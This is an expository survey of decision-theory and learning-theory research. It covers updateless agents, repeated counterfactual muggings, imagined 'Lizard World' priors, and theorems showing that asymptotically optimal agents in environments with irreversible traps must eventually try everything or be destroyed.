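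Withholding the relevant theorems may not keep an agent ignorant either. *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes a type of inductor that assigns high probability to the correct distant digits of pi after seeing enough of the early ones. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* reports a related mistake, in which the design was updateless about which logical theory it was in but not about the results of computations.

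Policy selection also seems to fail on a problem called Troll Bridge, for a different reason. An agent using the method must occasionally try policies at random to learn what they do, and a troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses as one of these experiments. An agent that starts out suspicious of the bridge crosses only as an experiment, so its suspicion is confirmed every time. A proof sketch, which the author had not checked in detail, suggests that an agent that starts out trusting the bridge also eventually reasons its way to avoiding it. Shortening the early stage only postpones this, because f(n) keeps growing and the agent eventually finds the same argument within that stage.

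### Binding a smarter self

*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) explains why coins are much easier to deal with than digits. In the usual models of an updateless agent, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only by observing. It can write a table that gives an action for every possible observation, and its later selves can follow the table without thinking. The agent understands the table completely, so it gives up no control.

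An agent becomes smarter as it learns mathematics. Its early self can't write a table covering every mathematical fact its later self might discover, so it has to choose a program to run, and that program will be more capable than the agent choosing it. The essay compares this with a person trying to direct a more powerful AI system. In both cases, the designer starts out in control but may find it hard to stay in control.

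Even where such a table is possible, filling it in is a further problem. Twenty yes-or-no observations already need more than a million rows. To fill in a row well, the agent must work out what would happen if it followed the policy, and the results are themselves information it did not plan for. It could add rows for those results, but filling them in would take more calculation. At some point it has to react to a result without having decided beforehand how to do so.

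An agent might therefore be updateless about observations and updateful about calculations. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it would lose money only to people who bet on its mathematics or exploit its reasoning. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* leans toward this approach but doubts that the two kinds of uncertainty can be cleanly separated. The losses would be easy to accept if bets on digits of pi were the only danger. They are harder to accept in bargaining, where, as in a commitment race, thinking alone can weaken an agent's position.

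*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* offers a more flexible rule. An agent should usually leave decisions to its later self, who will know more. This works as long as the value of deciding on an act now is no greater than the value the agent expects its later self to assign to that act. It fails when an opponent can see a commitment made now but can't predict a later choice, or when the later self will predictably misjudge the consequences. When an act matters because of its effects in other branches, the agent should use the beliefs of its most recent self that could still have made a commitment and did not yet know which branch it would be in. In the mugging, that is the agent just before the toss. The resulting promises are not absolute, so an agent that made a promise with one life at stake may break it if it finds that keeping it would destroy the world.

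*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of updateless agent, keep their properties over time. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the central theorem of *Understanding Trust* shows that one version of updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it has a coherent prior and is logically omniscient, meaning that it already knows every mathematical truth. That supports the natural reply for agents uncertain only about coin flips. The theorem does not cover an agent that still has mathematics to learn, although *Tiling Without Omniscience* claims to weaken the omniscience assumption.

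### One prior or every prior

The inequality between policies is a guarantee only under the prior that the agent used to calculate V(π). Suppose a driver in Chicken sees a car coming straight at him. The other driver may be a bully who keeps going only if he expects the first to yield, or he may be asleep. If the first driver's policy is to swerve when he sees this, he gets 1 in either case. If his policy is to go straight whatever he sees, a bully who knows this will swerve and the first driver gets 4, but a sleeping driver will hit him and he gets −8.

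Let s be his prior probability that the other driver is asleep. Ignoring the view is worth 4 − 12s, which beats swerving when s is below 1/4. A driver should therefore ignore what he sees if he puts s at 0.1, but act on it if he puts s at 0.8. Less extreme policies move the threshold but don't remove it. For example, if the driver commits to going straight only one time in three when he sees the car coming, a bully will still back down, and the threshold rises to 1/2. No rule for using or ignoring the view is best for every value of s.

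The driver could look for evidence that the other driver is asleep, such as closed eyes. But a bully who expects him to do this will close his own eyes. So the driver also needs a prior for how far to trust closed eyes.

If both drivers are updateless, each tries to choose his policy before learning the other's. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* compares this to writing their decisions on slips of paper without peeking, and points out that two agents who set aside what they have learned have no particular reason to end up with the same prior. They can therefore crash, as in any other commitment race.

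In practice an agent deals with only one world, and a prior formed by long experience of it may be good enough. Most thinking is probably harmless, and agents may well discover which kinds are. But a driver who chose his policy when he was sure he would only ever meet bullies can still go straight even when he understands that the driver coming towards him is asleep.

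## What an agent loses if it refuses to update

The driver who hits a sleeper chose his policy before he knew whom he would meet, and then kept to it. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that any strictly updateless agent risks the same kind of failure. Such an agent always relies on its prior, so the prior has to be good from the start. But agents usually form a good picture of the world by starting with a poor one and correcting it.

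### The same coin every week

Suppose the stranger in the counterfactual mugging raises the prize to $10,000. The coin lands heads, she asks for $100, and the agent pays. A week later she returns, asks for another $100, and explains that she is still using the same toss. She will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed tails, she would have brought $10,000 each week, provided she predicted that the agent would have paid that week on heads.

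An updateless agent that can spare the money pays every time. By its prior, paying each week is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. This value never changes, because the agent keeps assigning tails its prior probability of one half. After ten years it has paid about $52,000 because of a toss whose result it has known since the first week.

Demski expects many readers to pay happily at first and to feel foolish by the hundredth week, especially if the stranger uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. A commenter replied that the story is a single mugging with the payment spread out, so anyone who would pay once should keep paying. Demski's analysis supports the commenter, since he notes that choosing between always paying and always refusing has the same structure as the single choice. He later conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already share his intuition,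 and that his next one is stronger.

### Lizard World

Decision theorists usually give the agent a prior that matches the puzzle, with a fair coin and a reliable stranger. A realistic agent would have started with much vaguer beliefs and learned about coins and strangers later. An updateless agent of this kind will pay only if nothing else in those original beliefs outweighs the mugging. Demski thinks this is a lot to assume.

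In his example, the agent's prior gives even odds to living on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they reward any agent whose policy matches what an updateful agent would do if there were no such reward. In the original mugging, paying is worth $450 on average. Earth has probability one half, so a policy of paying on Earth is worth $225 under the prior. If the lizards offer $10,000, a policy of refusing on Earth is worth $5,000. The agent therefore refuses, even though it can see that it is on Earth and that there are no lizards.

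Many people would refuse the mugging anyway, but imaginary lizards could just as easily reward a plainly foolish action. Suppose an agent on Earth has a green button that pays $10 and a red one that pays nothing. Its prior gives one chance in 10,000 to a world where lizards pay it $1 million for each time it would press red on Earth. By that prior, each press of red is worth $100 and each press of green is worth just under $10. The updateless agent presses red, and keeps pressing it even after ten years without seeing a lizard. An updateful agent presses green as soon as it sees that it is on Earth.

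The agent can't safely leave all such worlds out of its prior. If it gives a world probability zero, no ordinary evidence will make it believe in that world, so it needs a broad prior to learn about unfamiliar surroundings. The Solomonoff prior, a standard model, gives some probability to every world that a computer program could generate, and more to those with shorter programs, so it includes a great many strange worlds.

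Another commenter objected that a broad prior also contains anti-lizards, who punish whatever the lizards reward, so the two might cancel out. They would have to cancel almost exactly. If the agent gives one chance in 12,500 to a world that pays $1 million for pressing green, green is worth about $90, and red, at $100, is worth only slightly more. Demski accepted that he had overstated his case and now claims only that, unless someone designs the prior to prevent it, imagined worlds will probably often influence such an agent more than its knowledge of its own world does. Neither of them calculated how much would cancel under a realistic prior.

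### Imagined heavens and hells

Ordinary Bayesians seem to have the same trouble. In the comments on Demski's essay, one reader imagines an agent that assigns a high prior probability to a God who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples. This agent updates on everything it sees and still never eats an apple. The reader suggests that a sensible prior would solve the problem in both cases, because it would give such gods very little probability.

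Demski agrees that updateful agents face this problem, which he calls the heaven/hell problem, but he thinks it is much worse for updateless agents. An updateful agent can lower its probability for a heaven or hell when the evidence counts against it. If its prior favours simple hypotheses, it may also assign elaborate gods a low probability from the start. Its designers can also correct it directly by giving it feedback on how good they think its options are.

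None of this does much to reduce the lizards' influence. The updateless agent weighs them by their prior probability, so later evidence and feedback don't make them matter less. A preference for simplicity doesn't clearly rule them out either, because they might reward the same behaviour in many worlds, and that hypothesis doesn't need a long description of Earth. Demski adds that if the agent can value anything only up to a limit, lizards who spread their rewards over many worlds have less to offer for its conduct on Earth.

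The updateful agent's advantage over an agent that refuses to update is that it can dismiss worlds it can see it isn't in. It can rule out Lizard World because it would see lizards if it lived there. But it would observe exactly the same things with no God as with a God who acts only after death, so updating doesn't change the probability of such a God. For that hypothesis, both agents have to rely on their priors or their designers' feedback.

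### Two conditions for learning

Demski proposes two ways to state a learning requirement for an updateless agent. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be that prior updated on everything the agent has observed up to time n.

His Learning-UDT condition requires that for every n there is a time tₙ after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ. The agent can't stop satisfying Pₙ after that time, so as more of these times pass, its decisions must be optimal under more of the distributions P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on at once.

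An agent that meets this condition gives up very little updatelessness, since from time t₀ onwards it does what its original prior recommends. But some priors make the condition impossible to meet. In the repeated mugging, P₀ recommends paying every week, while P₁, which includes the news that the coin landed heads, recommends never paying, so no behaviour can satisfy both. The same is true of the agent with the two buttons, because P₀ recommends red and P₁ recommends green. Learning-UDT therefore requires a prior that excludes such cases or gives them too little weight to matter.

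Eventual Learning instead lets the agent replace its prior only after a delay. At each time t, the agent chooses the policy that is best according to P_f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. Suppose f(t) is a tenth of t, rounded down. An agent facing the repeated mugging then uses P₀ for the first nine weeks and pays. In week 10 it switches to P₁, which includes the result of the toss, and stops paying. The agent with the two buttons likewise switches to green at its tenth press.

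An agent with this delay still pays in ordinary muggings. If the stranger tosses a new coin every week, then in week 50 the agent acts on its beliefs from week 5, which don't include the latest toss, so it keeps paying as long as the coins are new. Demski wants this behaviour, since he would like an agent to learn from experience that it should pay on independent coins, without being stuck for ever with one old coin.

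An agent that satisfies Eventual Learning gives up consistency over time. By the prior, an agent that stops paying in week 10 loses $4,950 that week and every week afterwards, so in week 1 it would want to bind itself to keep paying. The choice of f is also arbitrary, much like the length of the early stage in policy selection. If f(t) equals t, the agent is updateful and refuses every mugging, but if f grows very slowly, the agent may obey imaginary lizards for centuries. Demski uses Eventual Learning mainly to show how easily an updateless agent can fail to learn, and doesn't claim that rational agents must satisfy it.

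An updateless agent with the right prior might satisfy both conditions without changing its decision rule. Demski leaves open whether any prior allows this and is also broad enough to learn from. In a footnote, he says he thinks a researcher writing as Diffractor has made some progress on this, but he doesn't describe any results.

### Learning which prior to use

One defence of the updateless agent is that it departs from the locally best act only for the sake of a larger gain in some other possible world. Demski replies that a good reason according to the prior is not always a good reason. The difference doesn't show up in puzzles because the prior is stipulated to be right.

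He illustrates this with designers who know exactly what people value and can build an updateless AI system, but still have to choose its prior. With a very broad prior, the system would sacrifice people's interests for the sake of worlds nobody believes in. With a prior that already includes too much information, it would turn down bargains people would want it to accept. The designers would like to give it humanity's prior, but they can't write that down, so the system has to learn it. Suppose they have narrowed it down to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster. They would surely want the system to find out which is right and drop the other.

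The commenter cousin_it objected that an updateless agent can already use the result of a calculation, without a new decision theory. If one envelope contains $100, another costs $10,000 to open, and a long calculation would show which is which, the agent's best policy is to do the calculation and open the one with $100.

Demski's reply in the same discussion depends on whether the agent cares about worlds it is not in. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that it should value puppies or rainbows, and it can find out which. A world full of puppies is worth 90 if it should value puppies, and a world full of rainbows is worth 100 if it should value rainbows. Ordinarily, value depends only on what the agent makes in the actual world. Demski calls the hypotheses "nosy neighbors" if value under each one also depends on what the agent would make in the world where the other is true.

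| Policy | Expected value, ordinary case | Expected value, nosy neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever is valuable | 95 | 95 |
| Make whichever is not valuable | 0 | 95 |

An agent ordinarily does best by finding out what is valuable and making it, as cousin_it says, but with nosy neighbours it does best by making rainbows regardless of what it finds out. Lizard World has the same structure, because what happens there depends on what the agent does on Earth.

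Cousin_it doubted that such hypotheses make sense. Demski answered that they are mathematically sound, since a hypothesis can assign value to the results of computations, and some computations are good models of other worlds. He added that his argument holds even if the hypotheses are nonsense, because a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense that is hard to remove without learning.

The general approach takes its name from an earlier essay, *Open-minded updatelessness*. An open-minded agent still chooses policies by a prior, but it revises the prior when it thinks of possibilities that had never occurred to it. Ordinary updating only redistributes probability among possibilities the agent already has in mind, so a driver who had never thought of sleeping drivers would need to write a new prior that included them. A co-author commented that an agent might also revise its prior after philosophical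 reflection on how to choose one. However, others can exploit an open-minded agent by choosing what to make it aware of. The essay defines one condition for being optimal by the agent's earlier judgment and another for being unexploitable, and shows that an agent whose awareness grows cannot always satisfy both.

An agent that expects to update later may also want to remove that tendency now. Demski wrote in 2024 that nobody had proved that a fully updateless agent would not modify itself, and guessed that one with a broad prior would do so out of ignorance. Demski and colleagues have since proved a result that fills this gap for one version of updateless agent. They assume that payoffs depend only on how the agent behaves, so a policy that involves self-modification earns the same as one that behaves identically without it. But the proof evaluates every policy by the agent's own prior, so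 it also applies to an agent that presses the red button for imaginary lizards.

### Whether information hazards are traps

One commenter accepts Demski's account of the problem but denies that any decision theory can solve it. The commenter argues that an agent that updates is exposed to any "infohazards=traps" that exist, while refusing to update leaves it stuck with its first beliefs forever. On this view, no general rule can separate safe updates from unsafe ones in advance. Even an agent that updates only about which prior it endorses could meet someone who punishes it for doing so, because its beliefs about its own prior are also part of the world.

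An information hazard is not always a trap. In a single mugging, an updateful agent can lose at most one prize by seeing the coin. That is a hazard but not a trap under Kosoy's definition, which requires losses that keep growing. Repeating the mugging on the same coin makes it a trap. The table shows the agent's regret per week, measured against the best policy for the way the coin landed.

| Policy if the coin lands heads | Weekly regret if it landed heads | Weekly regret if it landed tails |
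|---|---|---|
| Pay every week | $100 | $0 |
| Pay every second week | $50 | $5,000 on average |
| Never pay | $0 | $10,000 |

Whatever policy the agent follows, its regret grows in proportion to time for at least one result of the toss. This is the same problem as the two-lever machine, where either lever may be the one that breaks it. If the coin landed tails, an agent that would have refused on heads can't undo the damage with later promises, because the stranger predicts what it would have done on seeing heads, before it made any promise. So the commenter is right about the repeated mugging, though many information hazards cause only bounded losses.

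Demski replied that he is willing to assume nobody punishes the agent for updating about its own prior, as long as the resulting theory still behaves fairly sensibly when someone does. He also suggested that the agent could pay the stranger only a limited number of times, or a fraction of the time, and so gain something from being updateless without sacrificing too much in any one world.

The commenter objected that an agent with five cakes can eat some and keep others, but can't do both with the same cake. Similarly, an agent that faces the same decision many times can be updateful in some instances and updateless in others, but it still has to choose in each instance. Demski thought this was consistent with his own view, which is mainly about repeated decisions. He added that an agent can even split a single decision by choosing at random.

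Both are right about the repeated mugging. Whichever way the coin landed, an agent that pays every second week limits its loss, but its regret keeps growing. An agent that pays nine times and then stops loses only $900 if the coin landed heads, but $10,000 a week from week 10 if it landed tails. Mixing the two approaches lets the agent choose how much to risk in each world, but doesn't remove the risk.

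They also disagree about what to work on next. The commenter would set aside general theory and study the actual world. An agent should ask where, given its past observations, it is likely to suddenly be "out of distribution" (in a situation unlike those it has learned from) and so perhaps in a trap. The commenter suggests research on which actions or lines of thought are most likely to lead to traps, and on safe ways to get information from humans. The second topic would make the early training of language models part of safety work. People could also list features of the physical world that give even weak evidence about which moves are safe. The commenter admits that looking for traps could set one off, and that people would have to decide which possible worlds they are willing to give up on.

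Demski wants to know what kinds of AI system people should build, and thinks theory can help even if it starts from unrealistic assumptions. Theorists can make the assumptions more realistic over time, and the main picture often stays the same. For example, general relativity replaced Newton's theory of gravity, but the two make nearly the same predictions in most practical cases. The commenter doubts that this will work here, because a theory general enough to cover every environment involves trade-offs that no design can avoid.

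### Assuming that worlds depend on each other only so much

Demski considers assuming that the dependence between possible worlds is bounded. He compares this with the assumption that there are no traps, which learning theorists often make. Nobody believes that the real world is free of deadly traps, but an agent that takes them seriously may have no good reason to explore, so theorists assume there are none in order to study learning at all. Similarly, an updateless agent cannot learn if one world depends forever on what the agent does in another.

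The repeated mugging shows how the assumption would help. Suppose the stranger's payments after tails depend only on what the agent would have done in the first 52 weeks after heads. An agent that pays for a year and then stops gives up at most $5,200. An agent that stops after nine weeks misses 43 prizes if the coin landed tails, or $430,000. This loss is large but stops growing, so its average per week falls towards zero. Stopping too early is then an expensive mistake rather than a trap, like pulling a bad lever that leaves the machine working.

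Demski concedes that reality doesn't rule out endless muggings or Lizard Worlds, so the assumption needs some other defence. He suggests that these dependences exist only in the agent's beliefs, as when it believes that the stranger's prediction matches what it would really have done. An agent with limited computing power can hold only finitely many such beliefs at once, so perhaps the bound follows from that limit. This seems doubtful, because a single belief can cover endlessly many cases, such as the belief that the stranger will use the same toss every week.

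### Bargaining between possible worlds

Demski credits Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor with another proposal, in which the agent's hypotheses bargain over its policy instead of being averaged with fixed weights. A hypothesis that demanded too much from the others would get less of what it demanded.

In Demski's small example, the agent starts with $500 and the stranger asks for $100 five times, each time based on the same coin flip. For each yes, the agent would have gained $10,000 if the coin had landed the other way. Nash bargaining, a standard rule for dividing gains, picks the outcome that maximises the product of the sides' gains over what each would get without a deal. Demski sets the no-deal amount at $0 for both sides, so the rule maximises the product of their final wealth.

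| Times the agent says yes | Wealth in the winning world | Wealth in the paying world | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Under the bargaining rule, the agent pays twice and then refuses. An agent that maximised expected wealth at even odds would pay all five times, because each agreement to pay adds $4,950 to its expected wealth. A richer agent using the bargaining rule and facing more requests would pay more often, but it would still stop after giving away about half its money.

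The example depends heavily on the fallback being $0 if the two worlds fail to agree. The agent could instead refuse every time and keep $500 in each world. With that fallback, the paying world would lose from any deal and so reject them all. Demski recognises this and says the paying world would need to get something back as part of a larger bargain between many hypotheses. He hopes such a bargain would also justify mostly ignoring Lizard World as too greedy, but he describes the idea as hand-wavy and leaves the details as an open problem.

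### Physics by the prior, mathematics by learning

A December 2025 comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* is apparently by Kosoy, since it links to her page of short notes, *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*. The commenter agrees that an agent can't be perfectly updateless and also learn, and compares this to the problem of irreversible actions. An agent that is careful about traps has to rely on its prior to judge what might be one, and that caution will stop it from discovering some opportunities.

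The comment proposes that an agent should rely on its prior about physics but learn about logic, including mathematics. The agent would be Bayesian or infra-Bayesian about physics. Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) as a framework for agents whose hypotheses don't include a correct description of the real world. The agent would judge itself on logic by its long-run performance as it learns. The comment says this idea can be stated precisely as a limit on regret in a framework called Formal Computational Realism, and that this limit probably implies something like Eventual Learning, though nobody has yet proved it.

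Under this proposal, an agent facing the repeated mugging would keep paying if the mugging depended on a coin flip, whose result is a physical fact, but would eventually stop paying if it depended on a digit of pi. Another commenter would also pay every time for the coin, but leaned towards never paying for the digit, because a world with a different digit might not be consistent. The proposal makes precise the idea of being updateless about observations and updateful about calculations. It helps less with the lizards, because whether they exist is also a physical fact. An agent that relied on its prior there would still press the red button, unless that prior already gave Lizard World very little weight.

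## Proofs that no learner is safe in every environment

Even an agent that updates on everything it sees may have only its prior to use in predicting what an untried action will do. When some actions are irreversible, this ignorance leads to losses that no learning method can avoid, and learning theorists have worked out how large these losses are in several settings.

Plaut and colleagues call the basic difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. As with the two-lever machine, one action is good forever and the other bad forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one. An untried action might lead to disaster, but an agent that never tries it might miss paradise. On the two-lever machine both levers were untried, so the agent had to gamble. Adding a lever known to be safe would let the agent avoid the gamble, but only by giving up the chance of paradise.

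### Why a safe lever is not enough

Suppose an agent knows that lever a gives a reward of 0.5 per pull as long as it has never pulled lever b, and it hasn't pulled b yet. In one possible world, heaven, the first pull of b and every later pull of either lever give 1. In another, hell, they all give 0. The best policy in heaven is to pull b immediately, which earns 1 per pull, while the best policy in hell is never to pull b, which earns 0.5 per pull.

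Until the agent pulls b, it sees only rewards of 0.5 in both worlds. A policy chooses actions from the history alone, so the agent has the same probability p of ever pulling b in either world. If b leads to heaven, an agent that never pulls it gets 0.5 less per pull than the best policy, so the expected long-run regret per pull is 0.5(1 − p). If b leads to hell, an agent that pulls it gets 0.5 less per pull than the best policy from then on, so the expected regret is 0.5p. These add up to 0.5 whatever p is, so under any policy the larger of them is at least 0.25. The agent can keep both at 0.25 by tossing a fair coin once to decide whether to pull b.

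Waiting to try b doesn't help. Over 1,000 pulls, an agent that first tries b on pull 401 has already lost 200 if b leads to heaven, and will lose 300 if it leads to hell. The two losses add up to 500 no matter when the agent tries b, even if it never does, so its expected regret is at least 250 in at least one of the two worlds. Over a million pulls, that minimum rises to 250,000. More computing power doesn't help either, because before the agent tries b, its history doesn't show whether b leads to heaven or hell.

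### Asking only that the agent does well in the end

Theorists who want guarantees in very general environments often accept a weaker standard. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) requires only that an agent eventually does as well as it can from wherever it has ended up. At each step, let V\* be the value of the best policy from that point on, and V the value of the agent's own policy. Both are discounted and scaled so that a reward of 1 on every step is worth 1.

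- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if V\* − V goes to 0 in every environment in the class.
- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of V\* − V over all the steps so far goes to 0 in every one of them.

The weak standard allows bad mistakes forever, provided they become rare enough. For example, an agent might face two harmless levers, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and another that gives it with probability 1/3. If the agent settles on the better lever but still pulls the worse one on steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it meets the weak standard but not the strong one.

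Neither standard penalises an agent for falling into a trap, and the same is true of other scoring rules that judge an agent only from the states it reaches. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent would count as optimal even if it actively pursued a policy that led it to hell. They think this is probably unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments where some mistakes cannot be undone.

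Even so, Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic environments that a computer program could simulate, if the discount rule is itself computable. Their proof can be illustrated with two worlds and a discount factor of 0.9. In the first world, "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0. Three downs in a row lower the agent's value by about 0.14, so an agent whose value approaches 0.5 must stop making such runs after some step T. The second world is the same up to T, but after T a run of three downs unlocks a reward of 1 for the third down and every further down. The agent sees no difference between the worlds, so it never unlocks the reward. Its value stays at 0.5 or below, although pressing down forever from any step after T would be worth 0.81.

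This argument need not apply to an agent that sometimes acts at random. If the agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores only about 14 times in the first million steps, but it never stops exploring for good. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses random exploration to design an agent called Inq, which is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment as long as it doesn't become more and more farsighted over time. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. It considers expeditions of every length but decides afresh at each step whether to continue, because committing to long expeditions would make its value drop sharply again and again.

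### Why an agent that tries everything gets destroyed

In the heaven world of Heaven or Hell, an agent that never pulls b stays at 0.5 forever when it could have 1, so an asymptotically optimal agent must pull b with probability 1. The agent can't tell the hell world from the heaven world before pulling b, so it must pull b with probability 1 in the hell world too.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove this as a general theorem. Their No Heaven Assumption is that, in the true environment, the agent can't come arbitrarily close to getting the maximum reward forever. Under that assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then any given event, including the agent's destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible.

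An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps returning to a recognisable kind of situation in which a fixed plan with a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Otherwise, the event becomes inaccessible.

A robot that passes the same switch every day illustrates the proof. Each press has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the robot and otherwise does nothing. Suppose the robot presses the switch seven times and then never again. Another computable environment is identical to the true one except that the eighth press brings maximum reward forever. Since the robot never makes the eighth press, it has the same experiences in both environments. In the second environment, pressing the switch again would always be worth 1, but under the No Heaven Assumption the robot's own value stays below 1 by some margin. The gap between the optimal value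 V\* and the robot's value V never closes, so the robot is not asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.

The argument works for any number in place of seven, so the robot must press the switch infinitely often. If destruction takes several steps in a row, the argument applies to each step in turn. A robot that has taken all but the last step of a plan infinitely often can't refuse the last step forever, because that step might lead to heaven. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma. The robot has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 presses, about a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000, and no chance of surviving infinitely many.

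The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. The event must either happen or stop being regularly accessible, meaning that opportunities for it no longer make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

The No Heaven Assumption matters because an agent already getting near-maximal rewards has little to gain by exploring. If its designers guaranteed it such rewards forever, and it knew this, it could stop exploring. But Cohen and colleagues point out that this would basically freeze its policy. They also note that every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time tries everything whether or not the assumption holds.

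Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it sees and receives. The theorem holds for either meaning because it covers any event. "Incapacitated" means that the agent can no longer bring about its own destruction. They defend the word by observing that a person or an autopilot with no way to destroy itself would have lost much of its ordinary capacity, and that mental hospitals treat even a pen as a means of self-harm.

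The definition of "incapacitated" seems broader than the word suggests. A robot that had built defences too strong for any short plan to get through would count as incapacitated, even if it could still do everything else it wanted. So the theorem shows that an asymptotically optimal agent can't keep living next to a switch like this one and leave it alone, but not that every such agent ends badly.

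One researcher wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't test this, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

### Doing well on average instead

Instead of seeking guarantees in every environment, an agent could maximize expected value under its prior. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which such a Bayesian agent may stop exploring. One lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns probability one half to "forever" and one quarter to the lever giving 1 from the very start, with the rest spread over later starting points. It discounts by 0.9 per step. Testing the unknown lever at the start is worth at least 0.5875, more than the known lever's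 0.5. But if the agent tests it at step 100 and gets nothing, its probability that the lever will always give 0 rises to 102/103. Another test is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops testing and may miss a reward that begins at step 200. Cohen and colleagues think stopping is reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop.

A Bayesian agent's average regret is its regret in each environment, weighted by that environment's prior probability. A prior is learnable if there are policies that bring this average to 0 as γ approaches 1, so that an agent with a long enough future loses almost nothing by not knowing at the start which environment it is in. The Heaven or Hell prior is not learnable. An agent that gives heaven probability h has an average regret per pull of 0.5(1 − h) if it pulls b straight away and 0.5h if it never does. Even when h is 0.9, its average regret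 can't fall below 0.05, however much weight it gives to the future. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses a similar pair of worlds to show that not everything can be learned, and calls the right behaviour in environments with traps a big open question.

Priors that contain traps are generally unlearnable for this reason, except in some cases where the agent can find out about the danger safely. The agent can still be Bayes-optimal, which means doing what its prior rates best, but that doesn't guarantee safety. At h = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal choice is to pull b. The choice is the same at h = 0.51, because h is still above 0.5, even though the agent then thinks it has a 49 per cent chance of ending up in hell.

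The Bayes-optimal policy may also take too much computing to find. *Computational complexity of RL with traps* considers an agent whose prior is an explicit list of Markov decision processes. When none of them contains a trap, posterior sampling comes close to Bayes-optimal in the long run and takes a manageable amount of computing. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again.

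Posterior sampling fails when there are traps. If the agent gives heaven probability 0.1, the Bayes-optimal policy is to never pull b and collect a reward of 0.5 per pull. An agent using posterior sampling has a 10 per cent chance of drawing heaven each time it samples, and it pulls b when it does. Until then its beliefs don't change, because the rewards of 0.5 carry no information about b. After 20 draws it has an 88 per cent chance of having pulled b, and it is certain to do so eventually. Under its own prior, its expected long-run reward is then 0.1 per pull instead of 0.5.

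The post originally left open whether some other method could do better in reasonable time. A later addition reports that the problem is NP-hard, even for environments without randomness. So no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the number of states, actions and hypotheses unless a large family of other hard problems can also be solved that fast, which most computer scientists doubt. Part of the difficulty is choosing the order of tests. An agent that can recover from mistakes can test things in almost any order, because what it loses by testing matters little over a long life. If a test can be fatal, the order matters, and ten tests can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

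The hardness result also covers some approximations. It rules out a fast method that always comes within a certain margin of the best achievable value, where the margin is a small constant divided by the number of hypotheses. With a thousand hypotheses that margin could be very small, so the result doesn't rule out fast methods that do nearly as well as possible.

### Fear of a trap that isn't there

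An agent can also suffer from traps that exist only in its prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies this in AIXI, an idealised agent designed by Hutter. AIXI starts from a universal prior like Solomonoff's, which covers every computable environment, and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward.

For any policy a computer could follow, such as "always pull lever a", there is a "dogmatic prior" that discourages an agent from deviating. It consists of an ordinary universal prior plus one more environment. This environment behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but sends the agent to hell, where it gets no reward, the first time it deviates. Suppose value is measured from 0 to 1 and this environment has 100 times the weight of everything else. The agent is then about 99 per cent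 sure that it will get nothing if it deviates, so deviating is worth at most 1/101, or just under 0.01. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

Experience never corrects this, because the added environment and the ordinary prior make the same predictions while the agent obeys, so no observation can change their relative weights. Even an updateful agent, which could rule out Lizard World by observation, can't rule out this hell that way.

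If the task is to predict a sequence of bits and the dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right, AIXI gets a third of the bits right forever, which is worse than guessing at random. In a bandit problem (a choice between levers whose rewards the agent must learn), it can get stuck on any lever whose average reward is above zero. In the prediction task, AIXI avoids this problem only if it maximizes the next reward alone. It then predicts well, because the threat of future punishment doesn't affect its choices.

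The construction also works on other Bayesian agents. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof by giving each environment its own twin, which behaves identically until the agent disobeys and then sends the agent to hell.

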